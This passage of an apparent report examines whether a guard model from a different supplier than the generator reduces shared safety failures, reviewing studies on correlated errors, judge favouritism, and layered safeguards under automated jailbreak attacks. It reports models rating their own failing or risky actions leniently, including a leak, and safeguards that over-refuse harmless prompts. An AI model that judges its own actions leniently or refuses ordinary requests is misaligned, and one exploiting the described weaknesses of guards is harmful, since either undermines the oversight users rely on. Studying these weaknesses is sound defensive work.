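Public leaderboards publish the individual answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two of these leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Looking only at errors prevents two good models from seeming similar just because both are usually right.

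They then used a regression to separate the effect of a shared company from that of accuracy. The last two columns of the table give the estimated change in agreement, in percentage points.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement by chance | Effect of a shared company | Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
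| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% | +6.6 | +5.0 |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% | +2.2 | +13.5 |

Choosing models from different companies therefore removes only a small part of the excess agreement. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies still chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Accuracy had about six times as much effect as a shared company on HELM, but slightly less effect than a shared company on the Hugging Face data. A shared base architecture, which Kim and colleagues could identify only for the Hugging Face models, added another 7.6 points.

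In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A buyer relying on the company names would have expected two different models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion about accuracy with a different measure. Many models assign a probability to each option before choosing one. Suppose that two models each pick an option at random according to those probabilities. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that they pick the same one, averaged over all questions. To find the agreement expected by chance, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and suppose that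 every question has *k* options. Then

c_exp = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(*k* − 1)

similarity = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The first term of c_exp is the chance that two independent models both pick the correct option, and the second is the chance they pick the same wrong one. If each model gives the correct option a probability of 80% on average and there are four options, c_exp is about 0.653. Two models that agree 75% of the time then have a similarity of 0.28. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and the maximum is 1.

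Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. If the trend continues, a deployer who upgrades both models to better ones from different suppliers may get fewer errors in total, but the two models will share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

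Goel and colleagues found that the effect of question difficulty was too small to explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Accurate models have only difficult questions left to get wrong, and any models might make similar mistakes on those, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and changing the architecture didn't appear to be enough to make errors diverse again. Goel and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary.

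Their check doesn't account for every form of difficulty. The formula assumes that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, but exam questions often have one especially tempting wrong option, so two models with nothing in common might both choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in both studies. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and more accurate models may choose them more often.

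Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in code, where stronger models had less in common with other models. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. The exam studies measure whether two models give the same wrong answer, while the coding study measures whether two programs fail the same tests. A program that fails one test in ten also can't score above 1 against a program that fails five, even if both fail that one test, so the coding measure tends to make a strong and a weak model look different. But the measures can't be the whole explanation, because the pair with the lowest score also gained the most from voting. Nogueira and colleagues' manual inspection suggests that the strongest models also differed because they avoided simple errors, such as slow algorithms, that several weaker ones shared.

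Better models, then, may not always make more similar errors. The studies also cover different generations of models. Ron and colleagues tested models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier systems, partly because of cost.

### From exam answers to safety checks

All these experiments compare models that do the same job. Because a generator and a guard do different jobs, several of the results mean something different when applied to them.

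The 60% agreement on HELM is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong. A guard has only two possible verdicts, so two guards that both misjudge a message always agree, and Kim and colleagues' measure would always be 100%. For guards, the important quantity is how often they are wrong on the same messages. Goel and colleagues' measure captures this, since for questions with two options it reduces to an older statistic that compares which items two models get right and wrong. It could be used to compare two candidate guards, but to compare a guard with a generator, someone would first have to mark each generated answer as harmful or harmless.

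The voting results also don't carry over directly to a guard paired with a generator. In a group of three, two bad programs can outvote a good one, which is why adding weaker models to GPT-OSS could make the result worse. A guard can only block the generator's answers, so even a mediocre one reduces harm. The effectiveness of 0.43 is therefore not an estimate of how much protection the bank would get from supplier B.

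A guard's errors may also overlap less with the generator's than two programs' errors do with each other. A generator may give the bank's customer instructions for signing in as her brother because her story is persuasive, even if it would classify those instructions correctly when asked about them separately. Goel and colleagues mention the broader idea that checking a solution can be easier than producing one, and suggest, without testing it, that this advantage may be larger when the models are more different.

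A third dataset in Kim and colleagues' study provides the evidence closest to a guard's work, because the models judged text that somebody else wrote. Twenty models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand and compared each model's deviations from the human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations had a correlation of about 0.65. Being from the same company added 0.02 to the correlation, an increase that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

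That correlation probably overestimates shared model error. If a human rater scores a résumé too low, every model that rates it correctly will seem too generous by the same amount. Measurements of guards have the same problem, because people disagree about what counts as harmful, and a wrong label can look like a mistake shared by every guard. Still, the résumé test does not support the idea that coming from different companies makes models' judgments independent.

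The experiments support some expectations about R for the bank's pair, but not a numerical estimate. R is more likely to be above 1 than equal to 1. Getting the guard from another supplier will probably lower R somewhat, but the particular pair of models will matter more than whether their suppliers differ. These expectations apply to ordinary or random inputs, not to ones an attacker has chosen.

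### What a direct experiment would need

To test directly whether models from different suppliers make the same errors, researchers would need a generator and a guard from each of several suppliers. Each generator would answer the same harmful and harmless requests. People who didn't know which model had written an answer would mark it as harmful or not under one written policy. Every guard would then judge every answer under that same policy, because otherwise a difference between two suppliers' rules could be mistaken for a guard's error.

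Comparing one own-supplier pair with one mixed-supplier pair wouldn't be enough. The following invented miss rates show why.

| | Harmful answers from A's generator | Harmful answers from B's generator |
|---|---|---|
| A's guard | 30% missed | 18% missed |
| B's guard | 22% missed | 16% missed |

If the bank uses A's generator, replacing A's guard with B's lowers the miss rate by 8 percentage points. Five of those points come from B's guard being better overall, as it misses 19% on average across the two generators, compared with 24% for A's guard. The other 3 come from avoiding an own-supplier pair. The two own-supplier pairs miss 23% on average, and the two mixed-supplier pairs miss 20%.

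The researchers would also need to find out why the extra 3 points occur. A's guard might be weak on the same topics as A's generator, or it might miss more harmful answers when they are written in the style of A's generator. To separate these explanations, the researchers could look only at requests that both generators answered harmfully. If A's guard still missed more of A's answers, the likely cause would be the wording or content of those answers. If the gap disappeared, the likelier cause would be a shared weakness on particular kinds of request. The distinction matters to the bank because a guard from another supplier may fix the problem with style but still have the same gaps in its training.

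An experiment with two suppliers would provide evidence about those two companies but little about suppliers in general. Six suppliers with one generator and one guard each would give 6 own-supplier pairs and 30 mixed-supplier pairs. The researchers should also record each model's lineage, since a mixed-supplier pair whose models share a base model would make the effect of using different suppliers harder to measure.

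Most of the effort would go into finding enough harmful answers. By a standard calculation, detecting the 3-point effect in the table with 80% probability would take about 1,450 harmful answers from each generator, or fewer if the guards' errors overlap. If 2% of answers are harmful, people would have to read more than 70,000 from each generator. Using harder requests would reduce that number, but the results would then not apply to the bank's ordinary traffic.

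Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. A bank's chat assistant doesn't have to meet that standard, so the bank could run a small version of the experiment with its own generator, two or three candidate guards and a few hundred harmful answers. That would be enough to detect large differences between the guards, but not an effect of 3 points.

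## Experiments on models judging output from their own family

Studies that use general models as judges have come closer to this crossed design. A judge is a model prompted to rate a piece of text, usually on a numerical scale. If judges overrate answers from their own supplier's models, a guard might also let through too much output from its own supplier's models, and the bank would have a reason to buy its guard elsewhere even if that guard were no better on average.

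Several biases can make a judge model too lenient. Self-preference leads a model to rate its own text above equally good text from other models. Family bias extends this to related models, as when one Claude model overrates another. Self-attribution bias leads a model to judge an action more leniently because the conversation's layout implies that the model itself took it. Changing supplier could reduce any of these biases, but self-attribution bias has an easier remedy.

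### The same action, presented as the model's own

Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept an action fixed and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, the model rated an action presented in a user turn in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" version, the same action appeared in an earlier assistant turn, as if the model had just produced it, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

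Khullar and colleagues separately varied who had actually produced the action, and in some baseline prompts they said who the author was. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models rated whether changes to real software worked, how risky insecure code was, and how risky certain computer and email actions were.

The software changes give the clearest result, because running the software's tests shows which changes work. In the baseline, a working change got a higher rating than a failing one about 99% of the time. When the model rated its own change, this fell to 92% in the previous-turn version and 89% in the same-turn version. Most of the drop came from the model rating failing changes higher. When another model had written the change, the figure stayed at 99% in both versions.

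In one test with insecure code, the models became five times as likely to approve a bad change. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whoever the prompt named as the author. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help. Khullar and colleagues propose that producing an action commits the model to it and so influences its later judgment, and that training models to behave like coherent agents may contribute. They have not identified the mechanism inside the models. The pattern also has exceptions, since ratings shifted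 in some computer-use scenarios that the models hadn't produced. The tasks were short and simple, so the size of the effect in long, realistic work is unknown.

They suggest copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating. A gateway that sends the generator's answer to a separate guard already does this, whoever supplies the guard. Even NVIDIA's self-check uses a separate prompt. Self-attribution bias is therefore a good reason not to ask a generator to rate the safety of its own answer in the same conversation, but it does little to justify buying from a second supplier.

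A supplier that had tested a self-checking model only on stored answers from other models would have measured 99% on the software task and missed the problem.

### Separating favouritism from quality

Self-preference can persist in a new conversation because it depends on the text. Khullar and colleagues describe earlier work in which GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and this recognition was linked to preference. Other researchers traced the preference to familiarity. Judge models tend to give higher scores to text to which they assign a higher probability, and a model assigns a high probability to its own writing.

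The same explanation could extend to family bias, since a model's writing is probably familiar to other models trained on similar data. Goel and colleagues used the similarity measure described in the previous section and found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. If similarity causes the bias, a guard from supplier B could still favour supplier A's generator when the two models are similar.

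Measuring favouritism is harder than it looks. A judge that gives its own family the highest scores may be right, because its family may write the best answers. Comparing the judge with human raters doesn't settle the matter either, because the judge may be generous to everyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with both problems by fitting a regression of this form:

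judge's score = usual level + β · human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a relative wrote it)

The usual level captures how high the judge's scores are overall, and β shows how closely they follow the human ones. Self-preference, γ, is the extra score the judge gives its own answers at the same human score, and λ is the equivalent for its family's answers. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the usual level is zero. If people score two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to an unrelated model's.

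Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this to 5,364 answers that nine models wrote to 596 prompts. Three people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness, and the nine models rated the answers too. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers more harshly. Claude and GPT judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

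The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, but large enough to reverse the ranking of two strong models. The estimates depend on how well the human scores measure quality, because any quality difference the raters missed could look like favouritism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from models outside the judge's family. They avoided potentially harmful prompts, so the study doesn't test safety judgments.

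### Family bias in safety judgments

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, used a fully crossed design to test safety judging. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote 1,000 messages in scripted conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. One model from each company then scored all 3,000 messages from 0 to 5. The Gemini judge gave its own family's messages an average of 4.14, 0.99 points above the other two judges' average. The GPT and Claude judges each scored their own family about 0.12 points lower than the other two judges did, which Keeman and Keeman interpret as mild self-criticism.

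These figures reflect both favouritism and general leniency. The Gemini judge gave the highest scores overall, averaging 4.56, compared with 4.05 for GPT and 3.67 for Claude. Since each family wrote a third of the messages, the published averages also show roughly how each judge scored the other two families. The table gives each judge's score minus the average of the other two judges' scores.

| Judge | Own family's messages | Other families' messages | Extra leniency towards own family |
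|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.99 | +0.56 | +0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.12 | −0.89 | +0.77 |

More than half of Gemini's premium therefore comes from its leniency towards all models. The Claude judge was strict overall but much less strict with its own family, so by this measure it favoured its family more than Gemini did.

Neither number measures bias alone. The Gemini judge gave other families' messages an average of about 4.8 out of 5, which left little room for higher scores. The Claude judge gave Gemini's messages only 2.68, but their gentle style may have justified a low score. A psychologist who had helped design the test rated a small sample of the messages, but Keeman and Keeman didn't use his ratings to correct the family comparison.

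*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, adjusted for these differences. It tested child safety with 500 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged whether answers, including their own, were acceptable. The researchers saw no strong sign of self-preference when they simply compared the failure rates each judge reported. They then fitted a regression to 7,489 individual judgments, with terms for how strict each judge was and how often each answering model failed.

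After these controls, a judge's odds of calling an answer unacceptable were about 30% lower if the answer came from the judge's own family. A judge that would otherwise reject 30% of answers would reject about 23%. This effect probably didn't show up in the simple comparison because the differences between the answering models were much larger than the effect. The odds of rejection were about six times as high for GPT-5.4's answers as for those of Claude Opus 4.6.

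Krishna-Kumar and colleagues describe the leniency as modest. Each judge's only relative in the regression was itself, so the result can't separate self-preference from family bias. The regression also has no human score, so some of the leniency could be a real difference of opinion. A supplier may train its models both to give a certain kind of answer and to consider it acceptable. For the bank, this could be just as harmful as favouritism, because a guard from the same supplier would pass answers that the supplier approves of but the bank doesn't.

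Unlike some other safety studies, *MHSafeEval* (2026) found no family pattern. Overall, the evidence supports a real but inconsistent effect that varies with the judge and is hard to detect without controls.

### Whether an outside model corrects more mistakes

Even if a judge favours its own family, replacing it with a model from another family helps only if that model catches more mistakes. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this on exam questions that contained a misleading hint. The hint might claim that most people or leading experts chose a certain answer, add an irrelevant detail, or give the user's own opinion. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B answered first. A second model, the auditor, then read Qwen's reasoning and gave the final answer.

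The table shows the percentage of correct final answers. Each figure for a type of hint comes from 200 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

| Who gives the final answer | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Irrelevant detail | User's opinion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no auditor | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o as auditor | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 | 82.4 |
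| GLM-5 as auditor | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 77.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as auditor | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 | 76.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as auditor | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 as auditor | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 60.5 |

All five auditors came from other companies, but only GPT-4o clearly improved the average. GLM-5 was the best auditor when the hint gave the user's opinion, but it made results much worse when the hint cited a majority. Wang and colleagues found that choosing the best auditor for each type of bias worked better than always using GPT-4o. Their method assumes the deployer already knows which bias a question contains.

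An auditor's own resistance to bias was also a poor predictor of how well it audited. Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of the majority-opinion questions correctly on its own but only 40% after reading Qwen's reasoning, a lower score than either model achieved alone.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the auditor should be a different model, but they didn't test Qwen2.5-72B as an auditor of itself. In their only same-family pair, it audited a much smaller Qwen model. That pair averaged 80.7%, better than four of the five mixed pairs, despite starting from a weaker model. *RubricRefine* (2026) compared a same-model verifier with one from another provider and found no clear difference, although three trials could have revealed only a large one.

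Unlike these auditors, a guard can't replace a good answer with a bad one. But the bank should still be wary of choosing a guard on its general test scores, because they may be a poor predictor of how well it checks another model's work.

### How much applies to small fine-tuned guards

Most of the judges in these studies are large general models. A small fine-tuned guard writes almost no text of its own, so self-preference in the strict sense hardly arises. The guard checks both customers' messages, which no generator wrote, and the generator's answers. Family bias can affect the check on answers, for instance when Llama Guard 3 judges an answer from Llama 3.

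Fine-tuning could increase or reduce a guard's family bias. Thousands of labelled examples may train a guard to classify text regardless of how familiar it is. But if the supplier's own generator helped label those examples, the guard may learn to reproduce that generator's judgments. None of these experiments measures family bias in a small guard. The closest evidence comes from Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study, in which the smallest judges, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, didn't favour output from their own families. However, they were general models rating ordinary answers, so this is only weak evidence about guards.

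Keeman and Keeman also tested seven smaller open-weight models as judges. Six had a more basic problem than family bias, either failing to return readable scores or giving nearly everything a 4 or 5. Qwen3-14B caught only 1.8% of the failures that the three large judges flagged together. Keeman and Keeman then fine-tuned the remaining model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, on a blend of the large judges' scores, weighted by how the psychologist had assessed each judge. This raised the share of failures it caught from 22% to 49%, measured against the blended scores.

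The resulting judge starts from a Google model and was trained on scores from judges made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, though Keeman and Keeman present it as independent of the large suppliers. All three judges tended to score empty warmth as empathy, and Keeman and Keeman acknowledge that training on the judges' scores can't remove a fault that all three share.

The CAREBench result gives a rough idea of how much family bias might harm the bank. Suppose supplier A's guard would miss 10% of harmful answers if it treated A's generator like any other. A 30% reduction in the odds of flagging would raise the miss rate to about 13.7%, and joint failures would rise by the same proportion, a little over a third. That would matter, but choosing a weak guard could do much more harm. In Keeman and Keeman's study, the Claude judge flagged 30.8% of responses to people in crisis as poor, and the Gemini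 judge only 9.7%. If B's guard missed 15% of the generator's harmful answers, the bank would be better off with A's guard, even with the family bias.

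## Measurements of guards and layered safeguards under attack

None of these judges faced an attacker who could adapt to them. McCauley and Schulz (2025), researchers at the security vendor HiddenLayer, reported in *Same Model, Different Hat* that a single manipulation can defeat one type of model serving as both generator and judge. This finding most directly motivates a separate guard, but they did not test a generator and a judge from different suppliers. They also attribute the failure to language-model judges in general, so by their reasoning supplier B's guard could fall to the same manipulation as supplier A's generator.

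### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a much more thorough test of whether safeguards fail together under attack. They put seven safeguards around one generator, then attacked each safeguard separately and all of them together. The safeguards were a guard model, two probes, a filter for improbable text, a statistical check for odd tokens, an added instruction that primes the generator to refuse, and an aggregator. The aggregator sends several altered copies of a request to the generator and returns an answer from the majority.

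They point out that under attack, "failing together" can mean three different things.

One is that an attacker can get past each safeguard on the same harms, working on each one separately and using a different message every time. At the bank, one message might get impersonation instructions out of A's generator, and a very different message on the same subject might get past B's guard. Both models are then vulnerable on impersonation, even if neither message would get past both.

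Two safeguards can also fail on the same input. This is what φ and R describe, because both models in a working system process the same message.

The last is the failure of the assembled system when an attacker attacks the whole pipeline at once, which is the situation the bank would face.

None of the three can replace another. Two safeguards could be vulnerable on all the same harms without failing on the same message. The assembled system could be stronger than its parts suggest, since few messages may defeat every part at once. It could also be weaker, because an attacker looks for those messages and some safeguards change the input to later ones.

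### How much two attacks agree with no safeguard present

Alotaibi and Ahmed first examined which harms an attacker could still reach past each safeguard, using 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and an automated attack that made a median of 720 tries per request. Before comparing safeguards, they ran the attack three times against the generator alone and measured how closely the runs agreed on which requests produced harm. The φ values for the three pairs of runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620.

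The attack succeeded on about 74% of requests. If two runs were independent, both would succeed on about 55% of requests, but the correlation between runs (φ = 0.620) raises this to about 67%. Some harms are easier to get out of this generator than others, so different runs tend to succeed on the same requests.

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Two attacks on a generator with no safeguards agreed about as much, with a φ of 0.620, so these figures don't show that the safeguards have the same blind spots. Only five pairs exceeded that value, by at most 0.026, and the uncertainty interval for a typical pair was 0.343 wide. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not distinguish any pair from the comparison. After a person relabelled the answers that had been hardest to grade automatically, none of the 15 pairs exceeded the comparison value.

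This means the experiment can't show that the particular safeguards in a pair cause their shared failures, not that the safeguards are independent. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily each harm could be obtained from the bare generator, the average φ for these 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

The six pairs that included the guard had a φ of only 0.014 to 0.110. The guard blocked nearly everything, so it had too few failures to correlate with anything. A low φ for a guard that rarely failed in the test is therefore weak evidence of independence, and it gives little information about where the guard would fail.

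The bank could easily misread a similar test. If the same harms got past A's guard and B's guard, its testers would need to attack the bare generator several times and see how much those runs agree before concluding that the suppliers share a blind spot. Two runs may not be enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed's first two runs with a second, better-trained generator, Llama 2, gave a φ of 0.504, but a third run lowered the average to 0.304.

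### Failure on the same input

To measure whether safeguards fail on the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 attack prompts and ran each safeguard on all of them. The filter for improbable text and one of the probes had a φ of 1.000, a perfect match in failures, but only because neither blocked any prompts and both let the generator's own answers through every time. Alotaibi and Ahmed noticed this because they had also run the generator without any safeguard on the same prompts, which they recommend for any such test. The guard, by contrast, blocked 786 of the 800 prompts and cut the share of harmful answers from 73.5% to 1.4%.

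A high number of blocked prompts can also be misleading. On Llama 2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but prevented very little harm, because Llama 2 would have refused most of those prompts anyway. B's guard could likewise look effective to the bank by blocking messages that A's generator would have refused. To measure what the guard adds, the bank has to count only the blocked messages that would have led to a harmful answer.

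### One guard against two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work with a different kind of automated attack, which made a median of only 24 tries per request. The table compares the results of the short and long attacks for the weaker generator, Vicuna.

| Safeguards in place | Success of the long attack | Success of the short attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
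| Guard only | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Aggregator only | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard | 57% | no figure | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | no figure | 83% |

The guard was by far the best safeguard against the long attack. The short attack got past it about six times as often as the long one, with a thirtieth of the tries. Across 300 attempts with each attack, 55 succeeded against the guard only with the short attack and 6 only with the long one. Extra effort can't explain this difference, so the guard must be weaker against the short attack's method.

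About 81% of the short attacks failed against the guard, which Alotaibi and Ahmed cite as evidence that it isn't useless, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. The two figures come from separate searches, so the three-point difference isn't a clean estimate of the guard's effect. Still, a guard that seemed to give almost complete protection against one attack made little measurable difference against another. If the bank compared A's guard with B's using only one kind of attack, it could easily choose the wrong one.

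The assembled safeguards blocked fewer attacks than their separate measurements suggested. When tested individually, the six safeguards other than the guard all failed on the same 47% of attacks, but when assembled without the guard, they let through 57%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also assembled four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone. With all seven safeguards in place, so few attacks succeeded that the researchers couldn't tell whether the other six added anything to the guard.

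The full system refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, more than the estimated 60, because it also refused 23 that no safeguard refused on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these extra refusals to the aggregator and the added instruction, which both change what the generator receives. A guard that only passes or blocks text shouldn't cause them, so the bank's pair would probably avoid them.

The guard would still make its own mistakes. Adding it to the bare generator raised false refusals from 8% to 26%. The prompts in that test were harmless counterparts of the harmful ones, so they were much harder to judge than most of what a bank's customers ask.

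Using different models as judges can reduce false positives if the judges vote instead of each having a veto. In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and Zhang tested all 20 ways of choosing three judges from six and found that, for several generator families, mixed panels controlled false positives better than panels of a single model. They present the method as a way to sort answers by risk, not as a complete safeguard.

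### Old generators and a single guard

Alotaibi and Ahmed used two small generators from 2023, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat. They deliberately chose a weak main generator, because nobody can measure whether safeguards fail together if attacks almost never succeed. On Llama 2, the long attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, which made the comparison between pairs of safeguards too noisy to use. A bank with a much stronger generator would probably have the same problem. The study also covers only single-message attacks.

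Alotaibi and Ahmed's study includes only one guard, so it doesn't compare suppliers. The guard's lineage is also uncertain. They say it has 8 billion parameters and cite the original Llama Guard paper, but do not name its base model. The original has 7 billion parameters, so theirs may be a later version. In that case, Meta made both the guard and Llama 2, and Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. The guard's 3% against the long attack would then come from a closely related pair. This would suggest that a guard doesn't need a separate supplier to stop most attacks of one kind, but it would not show whether an unrelated guard would have done better against the short attack.

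### Checks from different suppliers, without an attacker

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared suppliers, but without an attacker who adapts. The study concerns generators that take actions, such as deleting a database. Four general models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, judged proposed actions, and a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, covered part of the data. Yang also tested a rule layer, which uses no model and compares the text of each action with 174 fixed patterns.

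To show how much two checks are worth together, Yang converts their joint miss rate into a number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. Two guards that each miss 10% of harmful content and jointly miss 1% count as two layers. If their failures have a φ of 0.5, they jointly miss 5.5% and count as 1.26 layers, and if they always fail together, they count as one.

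The table gives Yang's results when a judge that refers an action to a human counts as having missed it.

| Pair of checks | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|
| Two Anthropic judges | 1.22–1.32 |
| OpenAI judge and an Anthropic judge | 1.34–1.44 |
| DeepSeek judge and an Anthropic or OpenAI judge | 1.26–1.34 |
| Rule layer and an Anthropic or OpenAI judge | 1.86–2.09 |

The OpenAI judge's pairs look slightly better, but its verdicts came from an earlier collection with no record of the model version or settings. The DeepSeek judge's records were complete, and its pairs did about as well as pairs of Anthropic judges. Yang therefore reports no advantage from mixing vendors. Haiku and Opus, two of the Anthropic judges, had 35 misses in common among the 560 actions that should have been blocked, compared with about 8 expected if their misses were independent. Opus and the OpenAI judge had 27 in common,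 compared with about 6 expected. R is between 4 and 5 for both pairs.

Using a different method of checking helped far more than using a different supplier, which is consistent with Ghanem's advice to add a check that doesn't learn from examples. But the rule layer was useful only on actions its designers had anticipated. It missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection about cloud systems, which its patterns were not written to cover.

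These results concern two checks on the same action, and a generator's failures might overlap less with a judge's. Yang also warns that the results don't apply to an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them while also trying to mislead the judge.

### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

An attack transfers if it was made against one model but also works on another. Shi, Yin and colleagues (*The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, 2026) tested altered images that made one guard block harmless requests 75.6–85.9% of the time. On guards with different image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers, the images had this effect only 0.7–3.7% of the time. Mitra (*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, 2026) found that attacks developed against one generation of Google's Gemma generators succeeded 12.3–33.7%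 of the time on that generation but only 1.4–7.9% on the others.

Both results are encouraging for a deployer who uses two different models, but they don't show that the models need to come from different suppliers. Google made all of Mitra's generators, and one research team made two of the four guards that Shi and colleagues tested.

Low transfer also doesn't limit what an attacker can do against a pair. A transfer test checks whether an attack made for one model also works on another that it wasn't designed to defeat. An attacker who knows about both of the bank's models will look for a message that gets a harmful answer from A's generator and a favourable verdict from B's guard.

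Alotaibi and Ahmed took 100 prompts from the long attack on the bare generator, 76 of which had produced harm, and reran them with the guard in place. Only one of the 100 then produced harm. When they aimed the attacks at the guarded generator, the long attack succeeded 3% of the time and the short attack 19%. A bank that relied on the transfer test would have expected a success rate of about 1%.

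Even a low transfer rate offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. If each attack has an independent 3% chance of carrying over, there is about a 78% chance that at least one of fifty will. The bank can improve its odds by limiting repeated attempts, whoever supplies the guard.

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a post by researchers who built and attacked their own layered defence, recommends testing the assembled system and hiding which part blocked a request. In a mixed-supplier pair, A's generator and B's guard may refuse in different words, which could reveal which one blocked it. The bank's gateway can replace both refusals with the same message.

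### What a second supplier adds for attackers

If B runs the guard as a remote service, it receives every customer message and every answer that the bank wants checked. The woman asking about her brother's account has then disclosed his illness to two outside companies. Harmful content reaches a customer only if both models fail, but a leak at either supplier would expose the conversation. If each company had an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 2%. The bank can reduce this exposure by removing names and account numbers before sending text to B, if the guard can still judge the text without them.

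The bank could avoid sending B anything by running an open-weight guard on its own machines. But attackers can download the same guard and test attacks on it without the bank seeing their failed attempts. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* advises deployers to keep their production filters separate from publicly available models. The bank could fine-tune the guard privately, though it may keep many of the public version's weaknesses. Attackers would find it harder to test a remote guard unnoticed, but the guard's supplier would see the bank's traffic.

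An attacker may also want the guard to block harmless requests. The images in Shi and colleagues' study made guards do this, which could make a service unusable for the people who uploaded them. If the bank lets customers send photographs, adding B's guard gives an attacker another component to exploit this way.

The two models can also process input differently, so the guard could approve something quite different from what the generator acts on. A's generator may be able to process a language that B's guard handles badly, or the gateway may send the generator the whole conversation and the guard only the latest message. A single supplier can design both models to process input in the same way, but with two suppliers, the bank has to check this itself.

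In Shi and colleagues' study, different image encoders protected each guard from attacks designed for the others. But a guard and a generator with different encoders may disagree about what a picture shows, which could let a harmful request through.

The bank can narrow these gaps by giving both models the same text and context, and by refusing input that the guard can't process in full. It should also test the pair on the languages and file types its customers use. Checking the generator's answer also helps, because the guard then evaluates the words the customer will see, however the generator interpreted the question. This check is less useful when the generator takes actions instead of writing, since a money transfer may look harmless to a guard that wasn't given the reason for it.

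## Shared base models and training data behind different suppliers' guards

Yang found no advantage from mixing vendors, possibly because companies often build their models from the same base models and training data. A guard's supplier usually starts with an existing base model, collects harmful and harmless text, and has people or other models label it. The base model, the text and the labels can each come from the generator's supplier, or from a third company whose work went into both models.

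### Where the main guards come from

| Guard | Supplier | Base model and its maker | Source of training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama 2 (Meta) | Meta's in-house testers |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | Llama 3 (Meta) | Partly Llama 3 itself |
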